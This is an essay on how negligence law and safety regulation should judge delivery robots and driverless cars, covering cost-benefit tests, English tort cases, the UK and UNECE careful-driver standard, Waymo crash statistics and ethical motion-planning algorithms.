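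Keating notes that judges do not put the formula in jury instructions, and jurors tend to dislike companies that priced injuries in advance. Keating thinks it is most useful where a risk recurs and the defendant has time to plan. A speed setting that governs ten million passes fits that description, whereas Menlove's haystack was a single, obviously foolish act.

### When English courts excuse a small risk

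English judges weigh much the same factors without the algebra, but they have also held that a reasonable person may do nothing about a sufficiently small risk. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Bolton v Stone* (1951). Miss Stone was standing on the road outside her house in Manchester when she was hit by a cricket ball from a club's ground nearly 100 yards away. The ball had cleared a fence whose top stood 17 feet above the pitch. By Lord Porter's count, about six balls had reached the road in 38 years. The club could foresee another, but the Lords held that it had not been negligent, because the chance of a ball hitting anyone was so slight.

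Lord Reid thought the case was close to the borderline, and said that a reasonable man would disregard a risk only if it was "extremely small". He also declined to consider how difficult it would be to remove the danger. If a club could not play at a ground without creating a substantial risk, he said, it should not play there at all. The Hand formula, by contrast, would excuse even a substantial risk if the burden of avoiding it were great enough.

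Operators should be wary of relying on *Bolton*. *Six and out?*, a history of the case, notes that the club, unusually, had no liability insurance, and suggests that an insured defendant might well have lost. It would not help an operator to quote the odds of injury on a single pass either. The Lords looked at what had happened at the ground over decades, and at full speed the fleet in the example would injure about one person a week.

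In *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020), the High Court applied *Bolton* to another bystander. Phoebe Lewis was walking through Battersea Park in London when a cricket ball hit her in the eye. A county court awarded her £16,911.84 because the council had put up no warning signs. The High Court reversed the decision. The park had at least 10 million visits a year, and its chief parks officer knew of no similar injury anywhere in the borough since 1989. Anyone on the path could also see adults playing cricket and would assume they were using a hard ball, so a sign would have added no new information.

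Someone watching the road for a bus may not see a robot coming from behind, and even someone who sees it cannot tell whether it will stop. This would weaken an operator's argument, by analogy, that its robots are plainly visible. Repeated incidents also count against the operator of a fleet. The High Court recalled *Miller v Jackson* (1977), in which cricket balls kept landing in neighbours' gardens. Lord Justice Geoffrey Lane held the players negligent each time a ball did damage, because it was certain to happen again.

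*Lewis* also quotes section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006, which lets a court consider whether requiring a precaution might prevent or discourage a desirable activity. An operator whose robots bring groceries to people who cannot leave home could fairly rely on this to argue against a required three-minute wait at every stop, but it would hardly help the operator argue against a 13-second one.

The Privy Council limited the *Bolton* rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty* (1966), usually called *The Wagon Mound No.2*. The case concerned the same harbour fire as the 1961 case, but the claimants were shipowners, and different evidence led to a finding that the ship's engineer ought to have known the oil might catch fire, although this was unlikely. Lord Reid held that a reasonable man would neglect such a risk only if he had "some valid reason", such as considerable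 expense. Stopping the leak would have cost nothing, so the defendants were negligent. Even if a court accepted that the risk from a robot was very small, the operator would need a better reason for not slowing down than saving 4.4 cents a pass.

### Gross disproportion and tolerable risk

British safety regulation requires more than a simple balance of costs and benefits. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner died when an unsupported underground roadway collapsed. According to HS Direct, the Board had thought shoring up the roadway would be too expensive. The Court of Appeal held that someone who must do what is "reasonably practicable" has to take a precaution unless the sacrifice involved is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The defendant has to prove the disproportion.

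SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a civil injury claim and predates the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, under which HSE now applies its test. The Act requires employers to protect the public as well as their staff, so it covers a company whose robots use the pavement. A breach of its general duties can lead to prosecution but does not entitle an injured pedestrian to damages. The pedestrian would normally sue in negligence, where the standard is still reasonable care.

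HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable") says that a company may have to take a precaution even if it costs more than the harm it prevents, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, but its nuclear inspectors use a rule of thumb as a starting point. Costs can be up to twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and up to ten times the benefits for high risks, before they count as grossly disproportionate.

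At the bus stop, this changes how long the robot should wait. Once it has slowed, waiting for the stop to clear prevents 4 cents of expected loss. The Hand formula would require a wait of up to 12 seconds, a factor of two would extend this to 24 seconds, and a factor of ten to two minutes. A three-minute wait costs 15 times its benefit, so none of these standards would require it. A 20-second wait costs 6.7 cents, so the Hand formula would not require it, but the rule for low public risks would.

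HSE also sets guidelines on how much risk of death any one person should bear. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets the limit at 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public who has a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". Above this, the activity is normally unacceptable whatever its benefits. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable, though the company must still take any reasonably practicable precaution. Risks between the two are tolerable if the company has reduced them as far as reasonably practicable.

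Suppose a commuter is at the stop for 1,000 robot passes a year, always with four other people, and one injury in 500 is fatal. If the robots travel at full speed, the commuter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury each year and a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, which is in the tolerable range. At the lower speed, the chances are 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2.5 million, so the risk of death is broadly acceptable. HSE says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. The limits also cover only deaths. Most people would object to a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a broken leg, even though a robot that posed that risk could still be well below the upper limit for deaths.

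Unlike the Hand formula, the guidelines set an upper limit on risk. HSE notes that tests based on costs and benefits have no such limit. If a precaution is expensive enough, the formula allows a company to impose any risk on anyone, which several legal theorists consider a flaw.

### Risks that run only one way

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) objected to settling a dispute between two people by asking what would benefit the whole community. He argued that victims should recover for injuries from non-reciprocal risks, which are greater than, and different in kind from, the risks they impose in return. Two aircraft flying near each other create equal risks of collision, but a pilot endangers people on the ground who do not endanger the pilot.

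A pavement robot seems to resemble the aircraft overhead, but its owner could argue that pedestrians endanger each other too. An adult weighing 75 kg and walking at 1.5 m/s has about 84 joules of kinetic energy, more than the robot's 56. On Fletcher's theory, people who walk on the same pavement have to accept the ordinary bumps, and the owner might call the robot one more walker. But the company that owns the robot is not on the pavement and risks only its property, whereas careless pedestrians risk injuring themselves as well as others.

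If the risk is non-reciprocal, the child could recover damages even if the robot had slowed down, and the value of the company's time would be irrelevant. Fletcher's theory would therefore affect who pays for the accident more than how the robot moves.

*Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate* (Slavny 2024) finds no compelling moral reason to treat non-reciprocity as decisive. Slavny gives more weight to how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. These considerations also favour the child. The operator could have slowed the robot for a few cents, whereas people who want a bus have to stand near the stop. Almost all the benefit of the delivery goes to the company and its customer.

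### Safety as more than a cost

Reciprocity is not enough to determine what speed an operator should choose. As Keating (2025) points out in *Reasonableness and Risk*, drivers impose equal risks on each other whether the speed limit is 55 or 100 miles an hour. Keating bases the choice between those limits on the special urgency of physical safety, because people need an intact body to be in charge of their own lives. The interests that a risky activity serves also matter, which is why an ambulance may impose more danger than other vehicles.

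Keating keeps Hand's three factors but rejects the economic reading of them, which he attributes to the judge and scholar Richard Posner. On that reading, reasonable care is the care a rational person would take if both the losses and the gains were their own. At the bus stop, however, the child suffers the broken leg while the company saves the time. Keating's approach would probably require the robot to slow down, even if its time were worth $50 an hour, and also to wait 20 seconds, because a slightly late dinner is a minor inconvenience. He treats negligence as a balance between freedom and security, according to a Jotwell review of his book, so his approach would be less likely to require a three-minute wait at every stop, which could make pavement deliveries impossible. He gives no figure for when a wait becomes too long, so a jury would have to decide.

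In *Justice and Reasonable Care in Negligence Law*, Wright questions the common assumption that courts decide what is reasonable by adding up everyone's risks and benefits. He argues instead from each person's right to equal freedom that nobody may expose others to a significant risk for a private gain those others do not share, however large the gain. On this view, the operator could not defend full speed by pointing to the time it saved. The question would be whether the remaining risk at the lower speed was significant, and people could disagree about whether a 1 in 5,000 annual chance of injury qualifies.

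The word "reasonable" does not settle the dispute. Zipursky (2015), in *Reasonableness In and Out of Negligence Law*, calls it both vague and ambiguous. Some writers equate it with rationality, some equate it with justifiability, and some think it means almost nothing and only determines who gets to decide. According to Keating, Zipursky would remove the Hand formula from negligence law and keep ordinary care as its central idea.

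A juror who followed Zipursky would ask whether an ordinarily careful person would slow down while moving a 50 kg load past children. Most jurors could answer without knowing what a minute of robot time is worth. They would find it harder to say whether the robot should also wait 20 seconds, since nobody has everyday experience of setting one rule for ten million passes. Keating replies that ordinary care may be no more than customary care, whereas the formula lets courts find a whole industry's customs careless.

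### What each person could reject

Contractualists judge conduct by whether anyone affected could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) compares people's complaints one at a time, so small conveniences to a thousand customers do not together outweigh one serious injury. Scanlon also thought that a low probability of harm affects how much care others must take, but does not weaken the complaint of a person who is eventually hurt.

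It is hard to know where that care should stop. If we compare one child's broken leg with one customer's three-minute delay, the child always has the stronger complaint and the robot must wait, but the same reasoning would seem to forbid most driving.

Other contractualists avoid this result by considering each person's prospects before the accident. James Lenman's *Contractualism and Risk Imposition* (2008) and Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) develop versions of this approach. Frick discusses mass vaccination, which can be in every child's interest beforehand even though it will harm a few. At the bus stop, the commuter could reasonably reject a rule that allowed full speed, because it creates a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of injury to save each customer 13 seconds. But on a route with ten stops, three-minute waits would add half an hour to a delivery, and customers could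 reasonably object to that when each commuter's risk is already down to 1 in 5,000. The comparison with vaccination is weaker for commuters who never order deliveries, because they take the risk and get nothing for it.

John Oberdiek's *Imposing Risk* (2017) argues that exposing someone to a risk can wrong them even if no harm follows, because it takes away safe options. If robots pass a bus stop at full speed all day, people who need the bus have no safe place to wait. A court could do little about this under negligence law, which requires damage, but a city could consider it when deciding whether to license the robots.

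### The economic reply

Posner and William Landes defended the formula as a description of what courts were already doing. In a passage Keating quotes, they wrote that Hand was only making explicit "what had long been the implicit meaning of negligence". Hylton (2024) likewise argues that economic theory successfully explains the common law of torts.

Posner also argued, in *A Theory of Negligence* (1972), that society loses when a company has to spend more on preventing accidents than the accidents cost. He would therefore reject even the 20-second wait. The bus-stop figures give this argument some support. Waiting three minutes on 10 million passes costs $6 million and prevents 10 injuries. The same money would pay for robots to slow down on 135 million other passes, which would prevent 540 injuries if the risks were the same. Someone who cares about injured children therefore has a strong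 reason to prefer spending the money on slowing down.

The argument works only if somebody spends the money on safety, but an operator that rejects the wait can keep the $6 million. Economists' usual test of efficiency, the Kaldor-Hicks test, is met if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose, even if they never do. If the robots slow down and the court finds that this was reasonable care, the 10 people they still injure each year will recover nothing in negligence.

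## Whose conduct the robot's is measured against

The bus-stop calculations help an operator choose a speed, but they are less help after a particular collision, such as one where a robot travelling at a sensible speed has hit a child whom a person pushing the same load would have missed. A court then needs a comparator, a real or imagined human or machine whose conduct it compares with the robot's. The same robot can meet the standard of care against one comparator and breach it against another, so the choice of comparator may decide the case.

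### Five candidates

The average human is the easiest standard to measure, because police and insurers already count ordinary drivers' crashes. Another argument for it is humane: if a machine injures fewer people than the drivers it replaces, waiting for a better machine means more people get hurt. But the average includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A motorist can't defend a claim by proving that other motorists text just as often, and it would be odd to give a robot company that defence.

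The careful and competent human is close to the standard that negligence courts already apply. This comparator gives pedestrians the same protection from a driverless car as from any other car, and jurors can draw on their own experience when applying it. For the delivery robot, the comparator would be a careful courier pushing a 50 kg trolley, who would surely slow down beside children. However, people disagree about how careful and competent this human is, and the comparison does not account for abilities the machine has and people lack.

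A robot's conduct can be measured against that of a human who never looks away or tires. Engineers like this comparator because they can simulate it. Waymo's model, NIEON, represents a driver who is not impaired and has eyes on the conflict. In 2022 John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated both the model and Waymo's software in place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's action. In 16 such simulations, the model avoided ten crashes and the software avoided twelve, a narrow lead over a very good driver. A model like NIEON tests reactions after a danger appears, whereas a careful driver might have slowed down earlier.

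The most demanding standard would compare the robot with the best available machine. This would push every company to keep up with the safest one, and it suits tasks that machines now do better than people. But one company's new sensor could immediately put its competitors' fleets below the standard, however expensive the sensor was. The best machine may also be best only in some conditions, such as on wide, dry streets.

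Finally, a court could compare what the robot did with what it could have done using its own sensors. Robots keep logs, so engineers can replay an encounter and test whether a better decision would have prevented the injury. Used alone, however, this test would favor poorly equipped robots, because a robot with one cheap camera could pass even after hitting a child it had no means of seeing.

### The learner and the expert

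In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent and experienced one. Mrs Weston was having her third lesson from a friend, Mr Nettleship, when she failed to straighten the wheel after a left turn. The car mounted the pavement and hit a lamp post, and he broke his kneecap. Lord Denning accepted that a learner may be doing her best, but said that "his incompetent best is not good enough". Nettleship recovered half his damages because he shared control of the car and was also at fault.

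A company testing a new robot on public pavements is in the same position as Mrs Weston, the learner driver, and cannot ask pedestrians to accept a lower standard of care while the software is still learning. Lord Denning's ideal driver also had good eyesight and made no errors of judgment, a standard no real driver meets over a lifetime.

Courts have been more forgiving when the failure was hidden. In *Mansfield v Weetabix Ltd* (1998), a lorry driver crashed into a shop because an illness he did not know about had starved his brain of glucose. The Court of Appeal held that he was not negligent. A robot company could make the same argument about a sensor that failed without warning, but the analogy is weak if the robot could have checked its sensors.

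The law can expect more of people with unusual ability. Under section 12 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a court takes above-average skills or knowledge into account when deciding whether someone was reasonably careful. In *Cervelli v. Graves* (1983), a pickup slid on an icy Wyoming road and collided with a cement truck. The judge had told the jury that a reasonable person is not exceptionally skilful. The Wyoming Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury should have been free to consider the cement truck driver's ten years of professional experience.

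English case law is clearer on whether special knowledge raises the standard of care than on whether special skill does. *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968) holds that an employer who knows more than most about a risk may have to take more than the usual precautions. *Wimpey Construction v Poole* (1984) likewise holds that professionals should be judged in light of what they actually know, but that the standard does not rise merely because a client pays for exceptional skill.

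The rule on superior ability should apply to a robot that can detect people in the dark. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 40 mph on an unlit road. Headlights would show a person in dark clothes at 30 m, but the car's lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detects her at 80 m. The Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, gives a stopping distance of 36 m at that speed, so the car can stop in time, while a human driver who first saw her at 30 m could not. If the car's software ignores the detection and the car hits her, the company should not be able to argue in its defence that no human would have seen her in time.

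The rule applies to the company because of what the company knows, and not directly to the car, which is not a person. The company fitted the lidar, knows its range and can usually make the software act on what it detects at little cost. This matters in practice. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian on a dark road in Tempe, Arizona, more than five seconds after its sensors had detected her. But the rule covers only abilities the machine already has. Whether a company should have bought lidar depends on what it costs and how many injuries it would prevent.

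A robot's superior ability can also justify conduct that would be careless in a human. Under the Highway Code, drivers should travel slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. On a road where that limits a careful human to about 30 mph, a car that reliably sees 80 m ahead may reasonably do 40. If the company defends that speed by citing the car's lidar, it cannot also excuse a collision by arguing that a human driver would not have seen the bystander.

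### Britain's careful and competent driver

Parliament chose human drivers as the standard for self-driving vehicles in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Section 2 requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a statement of safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes Great Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The minister must have particular regard to the principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and must assess the national fleet against them every year. The Act regulates which vehicles may use the roads but does not itself define negligence for civil courts.

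The standard of a competent and careful driver comes from criminal law. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, people commit careless driving if they drive below that standard, and dangerous driving if they fall far below it. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes it as the legal benchmark for human drivers.

The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart had considered three standards:

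- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident;
- safer overall than the average human driver.

Everyone who replied to the Commissions' consultation wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. The Commissions therefore recommended in 2022 that the minister publish a standard, and left its level as a political decision. The government proposed the first option, and 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which contains the draft principles published on 17 June 2026.

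The draft sets a standard "equivalent" to that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. It divides careful and competent driving into five kinds of behaviour: controlling the vehicle; anticipating, noticing and reacting to hazards; obeying traffic rules; interacting with other road users; and adapting to road conditions. Ten principles build on these. The sixth and seventh matter most for bystanders. Self-driving vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", and they should interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision. Other principles cover matters such as emergency services and staying within the vehicle's design limits.

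The department gives several reasons for not setting a standard higher than careful and competent driving. Such driving is already better than average, so the department expects fewer injuries. Nobody has defined a higher standard that a regulator could measure, and respondents suggested many of the same behaviours for one as they did for careful driving. A British standard above the international one would put extra requirements on developers and delay vehicles that might save lives.

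It also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions, because early British fleets will be too small to prove that they meet one. Britain has about five road deaths for every billion vehicle miles, so a fleet would have to drive roughly 600 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher.

The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation (CIHT) wants vehicles to be better than a careful and competent driver and to cut deaths and serious injuries significantly. It also considers the seventh principle too weak and wants vehicles to "prioritise" pedestrians and cyclists. ITS UK, a transport technology industry body, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions and objective metrics. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence, which drew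 80 responses, pointed out that the public expects far more of railways and airlines than of drivers, according to the Department for Transport's summary.

The lack of a definition is a serious problem for anyone who must apply the standard. *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, written for the department by Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, notes that earlier consultation and research had found no clear definition. Members of the public in the workshops tended to describe careful driving as a set of behaviours, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving test. When the Dutch vehicle authority assesses automated lane keeping, it imagines a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. An ordinary careful motorist, an advanced driver and someone fit to train as an examiner could well behave differently beside a bus stop.

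The ten principles are still a draft. The consultation on them ended in September. Lightwood (2026), a government minister, promised in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* to put a final version before Parliament for approval in 2027, subject to the responses.

### The same driver in a UN regulation

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules apply well beyond Europe, uses the same comparator. In June 2026, its forum on vehicle standards approved a regulation that requires automated driving systems, "as a general concept", to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The European Union, Britain and Japan backed it. The United States, Canada and China voted for identical rules under a separate agreement that does not oblige countries to recognise each other's approvals, according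 to an AFP report on CTV News.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the regulation was expected to take effect within about a month, but the legal process takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. It will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. Specialists have already begun to work out how to apply it, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a registry of vehicle rules, records a first workshop on 15 October.

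The phrase has remained vague as its use has spread. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, raised concerns about the requirement and asked for rules that can be assessed and verified. A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would leave manufacturers to explain how they apply the benchmark. They could simulate a reference driver, assess behaviours or combine methods, and the amendment would favour no single approach.

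An earlier UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, gives an example of a reference driver. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. These precise figures make testing possible, but they suit a car cutting in on a motorway much better than a child standing at a kerb, where a careful driver watches the child's face and slows down early.

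### Abbott's reasonable robot

In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) and his book *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), law professor Ryan Abbott argues that the law should judge a machine's act as it would judge a person's. If a computer takes over a person's task and its supplier proves that it is safer than a reasonable person, the supplier would be liable for negligence instead of strictly liable. A court would ask whether the computer's conduct was careless, without examining how engineers designed it.

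Abbott argues for negligence mainly because making companies pay for every injury a machine causes could discourage them from replacing workers with safer machines. Suppose that a company's human couriers injure ten people a year, six of them through carelessness. As their employer, the company pays for those six. Robots would injure seven people, and the company would have to pay for all seven. It would then have a reason to keep the couriers, although the robots would hurt three fewer people. Judging couriers and robots by negligence removes this bias. Abbott also expects cheaper lawsuits, because evidence about what a car did at a junction is easier to understand than evidence about its code.

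The example exaggerates the problem in one respect, because a strict product claim still requires a defect. A legislature could also remove the bias in the opposite way, by making employers pay for every injury their couriers cause. Abbott's argument therefore supports treating people and machines alike more strongly than it supports using negligence as the rule for both.

Abbott would also eventually change the comparator, replacing the reasonable person with a reasonable computer once computers are plainly safer than people at a task. Courts might base the new standard on the customary, average or safest technology. The standard would then apply to humans as well, so a motorist who hit a pedestrian would be careless if a reasonable computer would have stopped, even if no human could have. This seems to abandon the idea that negligence means failing to take care that the defendant could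 have taken, unless the careless act is choosing to drive at all.

### A computer driver with a human driver's duty

Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, also want courts to judge behaviour, but they still measure it against a human's. In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), they compare the vehicle in each crash with an attentive and unimpaired human driver in the same situation. Liability for how the vehicle drove depends on whether it reduced the risk less well than that driver would have and so caused the loss. Elsewhere they propose a statute that would give a "computer driver" the same duty of care as a human driver and make the manufacturer responsible when the computer driver breaches that duty.

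Comparing the robot with a careful person gives a reason to hold a company responsible for behaviour that no employee could have corrected in time, which ordinary negligence does not. In the case of the delivery robot that misreads a reflection, it would be enough for the child's lawyer to show that a careful courier would have seen the child, without finding the flaw in the training data or proving that another company would have caught it.

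The manufacturer can fairly object that this makes it liable even when none of its staff were careless, but motorists are already in a similar position. A driver with thirty years of safe driving who misses a pedestrian in one second of inattention is negligent, however hard it is for anyone to avoid every such lapse. The proposal's greater weakness is that it requires no more than the care of an attentive human. Koopman and Widen's comparison alone would excuse a car that ignores a lidar detection in the dark, because an attentive human would have done no better. Adding the rule on superior ability removes that excuse.

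Koopman and Widen intend their proposal to counter reliance on fleet totals alone, since totals can improve while some people become less safe. Cycling UK (2019) made the same point to the Law Commission, warning that automated vehicles would at first avoid other motor vehicles more easily than they avoided pedestrians and cyclists. If, for example, casualties in cars fell from 900 to 400 while those on foot rose from 100 to 150, the total would fall by 45% even though bystander casualties had risen by half.

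### What Waymo's crash figures compare

On the published evidence, this has not happened with Waymo's driverless taxis. In its newest comparison, dated 24 September 2026 and covering 270 million miles, Waymo (2026) reports 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. In its June update, which covered 220 million miles, it reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer with any reported injury.

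Waymo compares the number of crashes per mile its cars have without a human driver to a benchmark for human drivers. In the June update, it used drivers in the same areas over the same period and counted crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo leaves out places with too little driving to compare. It excluded Atlanta and Mountain View for that reason in September 2025, but had added Atlanta by the following June.

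These large reductions over a very large distance should be taken seriously, but the benchmark includes bad drivers as well as good ones, so the figures show only that the cars do much better than the average human. The tenth British principle sets a stricter standard, under which comparisons should use similar places and drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". A comparison with everyone driving in an American city meets neither condition.

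In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was similarly unconvinced that American results would carry over to London's complex roads. It also heard Jeff Tumlin, San Francisco's former transport director, question the companies' safety claims.

Counting crashes regardless of fault avoids arguments about blame, but the total does not show how many involved carelessness. Insurance claims are a somewhat better measure of carelessness, because they usually follow an allegation of fault. The Department for Transport cites research on 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than for the overall driving population. However, a low number of claims is not a defence to an individual claim.

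### Eight injured pedestrians

A hypothetical case illustrates the difference between a fleet's overall safety record and its conduct in a single encounter. Over a certain distance, ordinary drivers would injure 100 pedestrians. Careful drivers would avoid 70 of those injuries, but not the other 30, in which people step out too late for a driver to stop or can't be seen in the dark. A driverless fleet would injure eight over the same distance.

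| Who drives | Injuries a careful human in that situation would have avoided | Injuries a careful human could not have avoided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drivers | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Careful drivers | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Driverless fleet | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The fleet does better than careful drivers and far better than ordinary ones, so it passes a statistical test set at either level. It still fails five people, because it makes different mistakes from a human. Its quick reactions spare many people who step out too late for a human driver to avoid them, but its perception errors injure five whom any careful driver would have seen and avoided.

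The company will point to the 92 fewer injuries, and a regulator should give that figure great weight, because taking the fleet off the road would bring most of those injuries back. But the figure does not defeat the five pedestrians' claims. A surgeon who has saved 92 patients is still liable for a careless operation on the next one, and a court can award the pedestrians damages while leaving the fleet on the road.

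Whether the five would win depends on whose conduct the court examines. Under Koopman and Widen's rule, they would all win once they showed what a careful driver would have done. In ordinary negligence, each would have to identify a precaution the company should have taken, such as a lower speed or another round of tests, and some might fail.

The other three have no claim if a careful human is the only comparator. But suppose one of them was walking on an unlit road, and the car's log shows that its lidar detected her at 80 m and its software discarded the detection as noise. No human driver could have saved her, but this car could have. If the company had good reason to know that its software discarded such detections, she should have a claim too.

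People who know that a child was hurt also tend to assume that a careful driver would have seen the danger coming. A court could reduce this bias by having careful drivers face the same encounter in a simulator without knowing how it ended. If 90 out of 100 stop in time, the robot's failure to stop looks careless. If only ten do, ordinary care probably would not have prevented the injury, and a claim would have to rest on what the robot itself could see.

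## Programming a robot to minimise expected harm

Engineers have to decide in advance how a robot will choose its movements, whereas a court that compares the robot with a careful driver judges a movement it has already made. A common method is to use a motion planner, software that generates possible paths, scores each one with a formula called a cost function and selects the path with the lowest score. The cost function adds up what the designers want the robot to avoid, such as delay, jolting and danger to people. Danger is usually measured as expected harm, the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity. A planner that minimised only the total expected harm would apply a simple form of utilitarianism, because a given amount of harm would count the same whoever suffered it.

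### A planner with five principles

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a planner that also considers how a driverless car shares out risk. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2023, and later researchers have both borrowed from it and criticised it. The planner repeats four steps many times during a journey:

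1. It generates candidate paths and estimates the risk that each would impose on every road user the car has detected.
2. It sorts the paths by validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, for example, goes into a lower class.
3. It calculates the cost of each path in the highest class that contains any.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step, then starts again.

The risk estimate combines the probability of a collision with the harm it would cause. A neural network predicts where each road user will go, as a bell-shaped spread of positions around the most likely path, and the planner converts this into a collision probability, p. A formula estimates the harm, H, on a scale from 0 to 1, measured as the probability of a serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted this formula to US crash records. It uses the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle between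 them and the point of impact. It does not include property damage, age or gender. The risk to each person, R, is the highest value of p × H along the path.

For a valid path, the planner adds the costs of risk, discomfort and delay. If no path is valid, it considers risk alone. The risk cost has four terms:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Total risk | The average of R across all detected road users |
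| Equality | The average difference in R between pairs of road users |
| Worst-off | The greatest harm H that anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | A share of R for anyone who helped to create the danger |

Risk cost = w₁ × (total risk − responsibility) + w₂ × equality + w₃ × worst-off

The designers choose the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. The maximum acceptable risk is the fifth principle.

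Because the formula subtracts the responsibility term, the planner gives less protection to people who break traffic rules. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this would discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. Negligence law treats a victim's fault differently. Mr Nettleship's own fault halved his damages but did not entitle the learner to drive less carefully. A careful driver who sees a child misbehaving near the road slows down, whereas the responsibility term would make the planner give that child's safety less weight. Geisslinger and colleagues also accept that software cannot fully judge responsibility, since someone who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing an attacker.

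### Two paths past a child

Suppose the delivery robot at the bus stop can take either of two paths past an adult and a child. The figures below are invented and give expected harm in millionths.

| | Adult | Child | Total | Highest for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Path B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A robot that minimises total expected harm takes Path A, while one that protects whoever faces the most expected harm takes Path B. A cap of 2.5 on each person's expected harm rules out Path A. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kirchmair and Paulo criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), partly because its principles can conflict in this way.

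Weighting the terms settles the conflict but can have odd effects. With only the total and equality terms, the planner chooses Path B once the equality weight exceeds a sixth of the weight on total risk. But if the two weights are equal, the formula also ranks a path that puts 3 on both people above Path A, which puts 3 on the adult and 0 on the child. The planner would then endanger the child without making the adult safer. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a good reason to keep the equality weight low or to use a cap instead.

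"Worst-off" is also ambiguous. Suppose the adult faces a 30-in-a-million chance of a harm of 0.1 on Path A, and the child faces a 4-in-a-million chance of a harm of 0.5 on Path B. Path B is better if the worst-off person is the one who faces the most expected harm. But the planner's worst-off term ignores probability, so it favours Path A, where the gravest possible injury is 0.1.

### What the simulations found

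Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users did not react to the car, and gave the other principles equal weight. For comparison, they ran a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk.

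In a comparison of the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner imposed lower risks than the selfish one on people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, while the car's own risk was similar. But a planner designed to minimise a risk estimate should do well when judged by that same estimate. The simulated crashes are a more independent check, and in those the two planners did similar total harm to people outside the car. There were too few crashes to show whether either planner does less harm.

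Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the total, equality and worst-off terms to train a driving agent by trial and error on 1,300 real traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo, then tested it on 75 others. An agent trained without any risk terms imposed an average risk of 0.398 on other road users. With the strictest risk limit, the average was 0.099 for a selfish agent and 0.071 for the ethical one. This last difference is small compared with the variation between scenarios, so most of the improvement came from penalising risk at all. A car that avoids crashes to protect its occupants also avoids hitting other people. An empty delivery robot has no occupants to protect, so its designers could not rely on this effect.

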